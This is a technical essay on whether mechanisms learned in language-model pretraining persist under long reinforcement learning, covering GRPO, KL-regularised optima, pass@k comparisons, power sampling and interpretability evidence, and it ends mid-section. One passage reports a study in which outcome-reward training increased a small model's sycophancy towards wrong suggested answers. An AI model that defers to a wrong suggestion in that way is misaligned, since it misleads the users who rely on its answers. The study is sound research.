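# Whether pretrained mechanisms will persist as reinforcement learning compute approaches pretraining compute

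## What mechanism persistence means and why the amount of reinforcement learning matters

Mechanism persistence is the hypothesis that the internal computations a language model acquires while learning to predict text still produce its behaviour after later training. Here, the later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes its more successful attempts more likely. Researchers who compare models before and after RL have mostly found that the trained models use existing mechanisms in new ways. But they have mostly examined models that received little RL. Some developers now spend as much computing power on RL as on the original training, or more, and nobody has yet shown that the finding holds for models trained this way.

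### From predicting text to solving tasks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computation, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose published recipe many academic groups follow, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The resulting model is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions, but it can produce worked solutions because the web text it was trained on contains a lot of worked mathematics and code.

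Post-training is all training that follows pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective and applies it to example answers that the developer supplies. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example answers. Instead, the model writes its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and a scorer grades them. RL theory calls the model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. This is an outcome reward, which scores only the result and not the steps that led to it.

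DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model to make R1-Zero, whose average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek trained R1 itself with a little SFT, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. It also made several smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Many public "reasoning models" come from distillation and have had no RL of their own, so studies of them are limited as evidence about RL.

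### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. Suppose the policy samples four rollouts for a mathematics problem (R1-Zero used 16 per question), and the checker accepts the first and rejects the other three. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

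A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 | more probable |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | less probable |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | less probable |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | less probable |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives 1.5 and −0.5.

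Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in rollout 1, in the context where it occurred, and lowers the probability of each token in the others, whether or not the token affected the outcome. If rollout 3 contained a sensible "wait" shortly before an unrelated mistake, the "wait" becomes less likely too. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute a loss of exploration to this kind of over-penalisation in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They find that words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which are plentiful among the low-probability options of pretrained models, are gradually eliminated during training.

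When all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A GRPO step can directly strengthen only what the current policy has sampled. Much of the dispute described below stems from this limit.

Two brakes limit how far a step can go. One is clipping. If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it and the clipping range is 20%, the objective gives no further credit for pushing that probability above 0.12 on the same batch. The other is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

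KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference policy gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1 at some point in a text, and training moves the policy to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04 (with natural logarithms). If training moves it to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.51. GRPO subtracts a multiple of this quantity from its objective, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

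The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model in a short run with a fixed reference, but it may not in a long run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, because over thousands of steps a policy can "diverge significantly from the initial reference policy". With the reference updated this way, the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts from the base model but doesn't cap the total distance. Some researchers omit the penalty.

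### What counts as a mechanism

Here, a mechanism is an identifiable internal computation that causes a behaviour. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. The list is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. Researchers call such a direction a feature, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for features with more complicated shapes. A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections that carry information between them.

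Correlation does not establish a mechanism, because a direction can track a property of the text even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. Researchers test for causal relevance by intervening on the model. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model generates text and check whether the behaviour appears. In ablation, they delete a component's output, or replace it with its average, and check whether the behaviour fails.

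One example is backtracking, which reasoning models often do by breaking off a line of work with "Wait" and trying something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama-3.1-8B, a small base model. They ran the base model over the distilled model's reasoning texts and averaged its activations at positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the texts, which left a single direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack much more often, and control directions had clearly weaker effects. Adding it to the base model's activations produced no backtracking.

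In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran an ablation experiment that is still one of the clearest. They gave the base model Llama-7B sentences like "The apple is in box F", then asked what box F contained. They identified 72 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, as the circuit for this task. Then they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The 72 heads alone reached the same 66% accuracy as the whole model, while random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero.

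### Three strengths of the claim

"The mechanisms persist" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes defending different ones.

The weak version of mechanism persistence is that the same feature directions exist after RL. The causal version is that the same components still cause the behaviour. The strong version is the causal version plus the claim that RL has built no important new computation.

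In the backtracking experiment, the weak version of persistence held but the causal version did not. Ward and colleagues also derived a direction from the distilled model's activations, and its cosine similarity with the base model's direction was about 0.74 (identical directions score 1, and unrelated directions in so large a space score near 0), so the direction survived. But it did not cause backtracking in the base model. It led to backtracking only after training changed something downstream of it. A researcher who had found the direction in the base model and steered with it there would have had no reason to connect it with backtracking.

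The box experiment separates the causal version from the strong one. Prakash and colleagues ran the same 72 heads, unaltered, in three fine-tuned descendants of Llama-7B. The heads retained 97% of the accuracy of a descendant trained on conversations, and 89% and 88% in two trained on arithmetic, so the old components still accounted for most of the performance. But the arithmetic models had improved to 82% on the task, and the old heads alone reached only 72 or 73%. When the researchers searched for the circuit afresh in those two models, they found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus a hundred more. Whether that refutes the strong version depends on what "important" means. The enlarged circuit still works by tracking the position of the right box, and Prakash and colleagues describe the change as enhancement. The strong version holds up less well if the aim is to predict the 82% from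 the base model.

One experiment studied distillation and the other supervised fine-tuning, and neither applied RL to the model under study. They show that one of the three versions can hold without another.

The strong version is also the hardest to establish, because it claims that RL adds no new computation. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour, and that a direction which steers a model may be one of several representations of the same concept. Researchers can look for additions with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared list of features for several models at once and shows which features belong to only some of them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one jointly on a base model, an SFT model and an RL model. Such a search can find new features, but if it finds none, there may still be new computation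 in a form that the crosscoder does not represent.

### Asking from the outside: pass@k

Many studies never open the model. They ask whether the RL-trained model solves anything its base model cannot, and they measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

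where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five answers and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Pass@k with a large k reveals abilities that an average score hides. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, while an RL-trained version solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The RL model scores higher on pass@1, at 45% to the base model's 1%, but lower on pass@256, at 50% to the base model's 92%.

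Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. After 450 steps of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on held-out problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. Such a shift of probability towards good outputs that the model could already produce is usually called sharpening.

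Pass@k is indirect evidence about mechanisms. A model might solve the same set of problems even if its internals had changed completely, and it might solve new problems by chaining together parts it already had. A flat pass@256 curve therefore fits well with every version of persistence but doesn't prove any of them.

### The inference at issue

The RL-to-pretraining compute ratio is the compute a developer spends on RL divided by what it spends on pretraining the same model. The studies behind the persistence claim used models with low ratios. Yue and colleagues tested language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they say it is still an open question whether scaling up RLVR would let the trained model overtake its base. R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, trained for more than twenty times as many steps as their 450-step experiment. People now want to apply the finding to models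 with a ratio near or above one.

The amount of RL could matter because each update changes the policy that generates later rollouts. At the start of RL, the base model generates all the rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* says that pretraining equips the model to generate "plausible solution candidates", and that RL picks out and improves the good ones. After thousands of updates, however, the policy may routinely generate candidates that the base model would almost never have written. Small changes could add up to a new computation, or, however many there are, they could keep relying on mechanisms that pretraining built. We can't tell which from the training rule alone.

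There are three main views. On the selection view, RL selects and recombines abilities that pretraining built, and more RL makes that selection more thorough. On the rebuilding view, an outcome reward depends only on the model's answers, not on how it reaches them, so enough training will replace inherited computations wherever different ones earn more reward. On the resistance view, pretrained structure is hard to change late in training and persists even where a different computation would do better.

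The literature has not yet settled on any of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys work that mostly finds reuse of base-model representations, but it also reports a study in which models produced solutions after RL that were absent from their base models.

Much research practice depends on the answer. Studying a base model once is much more convenient than studying each of its descendants, and some methods assume that this is enough. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for instance, predicts in which domains performance will shift after post-training, using features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once) finds beforehand. Its main tests concern SFT, and its extension to RL is preliminary. If only the weak version of persistence holds under heavy RL, a researcher can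 still use a map of the base model to decide where to look in its successors, but she has to measure again what each direction does. If the causal version holds, a steering vector or an ablation result from the base model should transfer with modest corrections. If the strong version holds, examining the base model would, for most purposes, replace examining whatever a developer later trains from it. If long RL rebuilds the computation, researchers have to start again after every large training run, on models whose internals few people outside the companies can inspect.

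## The view that reinforcement learning selects among abilities pretraining already built

The selection view rests on the result that, in reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty, the best policy is the original policy reweighted by reward. This policy can produce only outputs that the original could already produce, and it leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded outputs unchanged. If RL works like this in practice, pretraining supplies the abilities and RL changes only how often the model uses them.

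### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the old policy gives to a complete response y, r(y) the reward for that response, and β the weight of the KL penalty. RL looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one. Call that distribution π*. The objective then becomes

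J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) goes through the same steps line by line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or a checker.

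A checker returns 1 or 0, so before normalisation every correct response gains the same factor, exp(1/β), and every wrong one stays as it was. If the old policy succeeds with probability p, the new one succeeds with probability

p′ = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

Training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with odds of about 222 to 1, a success rate of 99.55%. A policy that succeeds once in a billion attempts ends at about one success in 45,000.

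If the old policy succeeds with probability p, a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least −log p from it. For p = 0.01, the minimum divergence is 4.6, which at a penalty coefficient of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.46, less than the one point of reward for success. For p of one in a billion, the minimum is 20.7, and the penalty of 2.07 exceeds that reward. With a fixed reference and a substantial penalty, an ability that the base model almost never shows therefore stays rare after RL.

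In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive that, for binary rewards, the optimal policy approaches the old policy conditioned on the answer being correct as β approaches zero. Given enough samples, anyone with the base model and the checker could draw from the same distribution without training, by discarding the wrong answers.

### Resetting the reference policy

The limit on rare abilities depends on the reference policy staying fixed, and DeepSeek reset it at regular intervals while training R1-Zero. If each stage reaches its optimum and that optimum becomes the next reference, each stage contributes another factor of exp(r(y)/β). After n stages the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/β), which is the same as one stage with β divided by n.

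| Success rate at the start | After one stage (β = 0.1) | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9955 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.33 | 0.9999 |

Three full stages raise even a one-in-a-billion probability close to 1. R1-Zero's run was long enough for 26 stages of 400 steps each, although 400 steps may not be enough to reach an optimum.

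A small penalty has the same effect without any resets. Academic experiments often set β between 0.001 and 0.01. Even at 0.01, the optimal policy would in theory multiply the odds of success by exp(100), a number with 44 digits. GRPO rescales its rewards, so its optimum differs somewhat in form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives that optimum for binary rewards and a fixed reference, and shows that the success rate under repeated updates converges to a value above the reference policy's. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping early.

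Even after many stages, the formula still describes a reweighted base model, but that description no longer rules out much. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has some probability under the base model, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. The claim that RL only reweights what the base model could already produce is therefore true of any behaviour. The selection view has content only if it concerns responses that someone could find in the base model with a realistic number of samples.

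### Whether a success is ever sampled

The formula describes an exact optimum over all possible responses, but the training algorithm learns only from the responses it samples, so the stages in the table can't begin until it samples a correct one. With a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 15% of the time, so learning starts within a few visits to the problem. With a success rate of one in a billion, if DeepSeek had spent all 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training on one problem, with 16 rollouts per step, the chance of getting even one correct answer would have been about 1 in 6,000.

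Under heavy RL, then, the binding limit is whether the policy ever samples a success, rather than the KL penalty, and developers can relax that limit too. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each step right once in a thousand tries when the earlier ones are correct, so its chance of solving the whole problem is one in a billion. A developer can supply the first two steps and ask only for the third. The model now succeeds about once in a thousand rollouts, and one stage of training with β = 0.1 raises its success rate on that step to 0.96. The developer then repeats the training with only the first step supplied, and later with none. If what the model learned about each step carries over when it has to write the earlier steps itself, it will solve the full problem about 88% of the time.

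*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that curricula can take a model beyond its base in this way, and cites earlier work in which Amani and colleagues show the model part of a worked rationale. A defender of selection can accept the example, since the base model could already produce every step and RL only combined them. But nobody would have found the combined solution by sampling from the base model, so the example contradicts the view that RL only selects whole solutions.

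### Crossing pass@k curves

If RL only reweights abilities the base model already has, the base model should be able to solve whatever the trained model can, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each with a version that another group had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. On six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 answers sampled per problem, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook trained ones in code and visual mathematics, although the starting models in those tests had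 already been through some post-training.

The starting models had already solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those and four others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical responses. They tested this on only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons of solved problems.

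A comparison with distillation shows that the pass@k test can detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same starting model on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with an RL algorithm called DAPO. With 256 samples per problem, fine-tuning kept or widened the set of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. Rajani, Gema and colleagues likewise conclude in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that GRPO amplifies existing skills while fine-tuning replaces them, but they call their evidence preliminary.

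Wu and colleagues also repeated the count with far more samples, between 1,024 and 8,192 per question on most benchmarks. They made six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including one pair from an unusually long training run. The RL-trained models solved 93 to 99% of the questions that their starting models had solved, and at most 2% of the questions they solved were ones the starting models had not. In every comparison, the RL-trained model lost more questions than it gained. Skywork-OR1-7B, for example, kept 2,685 questions, gained 26 and lost 86. Most of the starting models were distilled, so these figures show how little RL added to models that already reasoned at length, and they are weaker evidence about RL on a true base model.

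This is good evidence that RL at the scale tested adds few abilities, but it is weaker evidence for the theory of reweighting. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, because it never lowers the success rate on any question. The observed losses in pass@k must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that all problems share the same model weights, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

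The other reason is that a base model may be able to solve a problem it never solved in testing. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.00037 (at 95% confidence). One stage of reweighting with β = 0.1 would lift that to 0.89. So even when a trained model reliably solves a problem on which its base failed 8,192 times, training may have only reweighted the base model's outputs.

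The same experiments provide the best reason to expect that RL will keep selecting among pretrained abilities at higher compute. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 450 steps, after which it solved 42.5% of its training problems on the first attempt. The base model could solve 67.2% of them within 256 attempts. One stage of ideal reweighting would raise a success rate from 1 in 256 to 0.99, so the run fell far short of what selection alone could have achieved. The other five RL algorithms in the study left similar gaps. A developer could therefore spend much more on RL and keep improving the model without it needing any ability that the base model lacked.

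### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k measures only whether a model's final answer is correct, not how the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Lucky guesses help the base model more than the RL model because its answers vary more, which could partly explain why their pass@k curves cross. Wen and colleagues, whose objection Wu and colleagues describe, proposed counting a sample only if its reasoning is also correct, and RL looks better by that measure.

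Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind the base model at large k.

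Judging whether reasoning is sound is harder than these tallies make it seem. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about what the 900 residents of a town own. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds two others and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is correct. The model could clearly use the right method, as the selection view requires, but a strict grader would have failed the solution.

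The results on code are better evidence against the objection. A program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the curves cross on code too. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics at the largest values of k, but not the whole pattern.

### Sharpening without a reward

Some researchers have left out the reward and sharpened a model using only its own probabilities. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside information. They use "sharpening" to mean moving probability towards the responses that the model itself scores highest. They suggest that a model may give a good response a high probability yet rarely produce it. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response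 is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method does it efficiently for every model.

In the KL formula, if the reward is log π₀(y), then exp(r/β) is π₀(y) raised to the power 1/β, and the optimum is proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/3 that is the fourth power, so a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Huang, Block and colleagues found that drawing 50 responses from a model and keeping the most probable often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. They also prove a version of the sampling limit, showing that any method that only samples from the base model and scores the results needs a number of samples that grows with the average of 1/π₀ for the best response. RL that deliberately explores can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the class of models.

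In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from a base model's distribution over whole responses, raised to the fourth power, without further training. Lowering the sampling temperature does not achieve this, because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose token A leads to one response with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. Squaring and renormalizing the token probabilities raises that to 69%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 43%, because A leads to the most probable response.

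To sample whole responses in this way, Karan and Du generate a block of text, pick a random position, and let the model rewrite everything after it. They then keep or reject the new version according to a rule that favours text the base model finds more probable, and repeat this ten times per block. The procedure costs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B they report these accuracies, in per cent:

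| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

With power sampling, a model without RL training comes within four points of an RL-trained one on the subject the latter was trained on, and beats it on code. Power sampling also avoids the loss at large k, where it matches the base model. However, low temperature alone accounts for three quarters of its gain on MATH500. The paper's largest margin, 60 points on code for Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini, is in large part because GRPO training made the model worse at code.

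*Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat these results in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a sampler 7 to 40 times faster. Power sampling helps much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. It scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, against 13.33% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% on the 2022 to 2024 problems, against 11.1%. More of its responses ended in repetition or without an answer. The model could solve more of these problems, since ordinary sampling solved 30% of the 120 within 16 attempts and only 10% with one, but the correct responses weren't the ones it gave the highest probability. Sharpening the base model's distribution can substitute for RL where correct responses are already probable, but on harder problems a checker adds information that the probabilities lack.

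### One format from the pretraining mix

The base models in most of these studies have undisclosed pretraining data, so nobody can trace a behaviour to the data it came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. The mix included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 contain code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are prose. The researchers then ran RL on school word problems and tracked which format the models used.

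A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats came to write almost everything in TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the training problems, and its accuracy rose most at the same time. This is selection in a literal sense, because that format came from a known part of the pretraining data.

The ideal reweighting described by the formula multiplies all correct answers to a problem by the same factor, so several formats that yield correct answers should survive in proportion. In practice, however, one format drove out the others, and it wasn't always the best one. In a model that began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, RL settled on TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares hardly changed, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and overall accuracy fell,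 since TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the outset. In a billion-parameter model, RL settled on prose, which had started out as the rarest format.

The KL penalty also had effects that the exact optimum does not predict. At the optimum, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 should give almost the same policy, but Zhao and colleagues found that the larger one preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 steady, while first-attempt accuracy was similar for both. Yue and colleagues, however, found that adding a penalty of 0.001 lowered pass@128 considerably. Training runs stop well short of the optimum, and the policy they reach depends on the path training takes.

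RL also improved the models on problems they had not trained on. After training only on the school problems, three of the five billion-parameter models gained about ten points on the harder MATH-500, with one rising from 33.4% to 43.8%. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why training on one problem helps with another, which depends on what processing the problems share inside the network.

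### From outputs to internal computation

Everything so far concerns the probabilities of outputs, not the computation that produces them. Even if RL perfectly sharpens those probabilities, it does not follow that the pretrained mechanisms persist.

The formula reweights complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so a trained network has to turn the reweighting into token probabilities. As the penalty approaches zero, each token's new probability approaches its old one multiplied by the base model's chance of eventual success after that token and divided by its chance of success before it. Suppose that at some point in a solution the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, and that it succeeds 10% of the time after "so" and 60% after "wait". Its overall success rate from that point is 15%. The sharpened policy gives "so" a probability of 0.9 ×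 0.10/0.15, or 0.6, and "wait" 0.4.

To output that 0.4 in a single pass, the network has to represent in some form that "wait" leads to success six times as often. Next-token prediction does not directly require this. Pretraining may have built a feature that tracks whether a line of work is going wrong, in which case RL may only have to connect that feature to the choice of token. If there is no such feature, RL has to build the estimate from scratch. The output probabilities would be identical in both cases. Power sampling avoids the question because an outside procedure does the searching and leaves the network unchanged. A trained network has to do the equivalent work within its own weights, and the hardness result of Huang, Block and colleagues means that no efficient general shortcut is known.

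The amount of new computation could still be small. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution departs from the base distribution mainly at a sparse set of tokens where the base model is uncertain. Training could leave most of a network's processing unchanged and alter only what happens at those tokens. This makes reuse of pretrained mechanisms plausible, but a large change in internal processing can also produce a small change in outputs.

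New solutions also do not prove that reinforcement learning built new mechanisms. The three-step curriculum ends with solutions that the base model would essentially never write, but the trained network might produce them entirely by using old components in a new order.

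## The view that long training on outcomes would rebuild a model's internal computation

People who hold the rebuilding view can accept nearly all the evidence for selection. They think short RL runs reuse what pretraining built because the runs end before any alternative improves the reward. They expect long runs to differ, based on four arguments about what the reward does not preserve, how soon the gains from reuse run out, how much compute written reasoning takes, and how varied the training tasks are.

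### What the reward leaves unprotected

In pretraining, losing a mechanism that helps predict some kind of text raises the loss, so training tends to keep the mechanism. RL with an outcome reward usually doesn't include the prediction loss, so it lacks this protection. If a different computation succeeds more often and training can reach it, the updates will favour it, without any separate penalty for losing the old one.

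This argument assumes that the inherited mechanism earns the model less reward than an alternative would, and that a series of small weight changes can lead to that alternative without reward falling much on the way.

RL puts little pressure on a pretrained mechanism that already works. If a model solves a problem 99.9% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group succeed in about 98% of groups, and the advantages in those groups are zero. If the model solves it 70% of the time, more than 99% of groups contain a failure and so produce an update. The argument therefore implies that RL would replace the mechanisms for tasks the model still fails, but would mostly leave alone those for reading English or adding small numbers, unless an update for a harder problem happened to disturb them.

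Even short RL changes things that the reward does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt in the main runs included another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, while the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They then measured sycophancy, here the extent to which a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers towards it. To predict how it would change, they used the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

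ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, s is one response's score for that trait, ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability, and Δs is the change in that response's score. The covariance term, called selection, measures how much more common responses with the trait become. The other term, called transmission, measures how much the update changes the score of the same response.

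Suppose half of a model's responses activate an internal feature at strength 1 and the rest do not activate it. An update raises the share of responses that activate the feature to 60%, but weakens the activation on those same texts to 0.8. The change in frequency (selection) adds 0.10 to the average activation, and the weakening (transmission) subtracts 0.12. The average therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.48 even though the behaviour has become more common, and a researcher who tracked only the average would conclude that little had happened.

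Large transmission terms would be evidence for the rebuilding view, but not proof, because a concept's direction can rotate while the computation stays much the same. For sycophancy, the term is zero by definition, because a sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever checkpoint wrote it. Selection alone closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy over 100 updates. Soubki and colleagues also ran experiments on internal features, where they trained only the layers above the one they were reading, which fixed transmission at zero. Their results show that selection can change traits nobody targeted, but not how much the representations would have changed if the whole network had been trained.

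The best reply to the argument is that training may have no rewarded path to a new computation. In a toy policy with 16 possible responses to each prompt, Soubki and colleagues found that training could not increase a trait that no response displayed, however closely the trait went with reward. A neural network is less restricted than a table of responses, because an update on one response also alters others and can leave a partial computation that later updates build on. But each stage still has to earn some reward. Networks that learn games by RL alone show that training on outcomes can build elaborate computation from random weights. Those networks start with no working computation to replace, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens when one already exists.

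### Why reuse would come first

Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If g_R is that direction and g_z is the direction that most increases some behaviour z, then under idealised training the behaviour changes at the rate

dE[z]/dτ = g_z · g_R

where τ is training time. Both gradients can be computed before RL begins. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) does this for the length of responses in three settings, and compares the predicted change with what happens early in GRPO training.

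The gradient is large for an inherited mechanism that already feeds into the output, because a small change in one connection can alter many answers. For a new computation that needs several connections at once, the gradient stays close to zero until most of them are in place. Rebuilders conclude that RL will use up the improvements available from small changes before it builds new computations.

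A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates this order. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts and has a mean advantage Ā, each batch adds an amount proportional to πĀ to its log-weight. It follows that if the behaviour's rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, its log-odds grow in proportion to gπ(1−π). An inherited method that appears in half of all rollouts and is better than the alternatives by only 0.2 standard deviations has a rate of 0.05. A new method that is better by 2 standard deviations but appears in one rollout in a thousand has a rate of 0.002, so the inherited method gains 25 times as fast despite having a tenth of the advantage. Once the inherited method appears in 99% of rollouts, its rate drops to 0.002. If the new method still appears as often as before and has kept its advantage, the two then grow equally fast.

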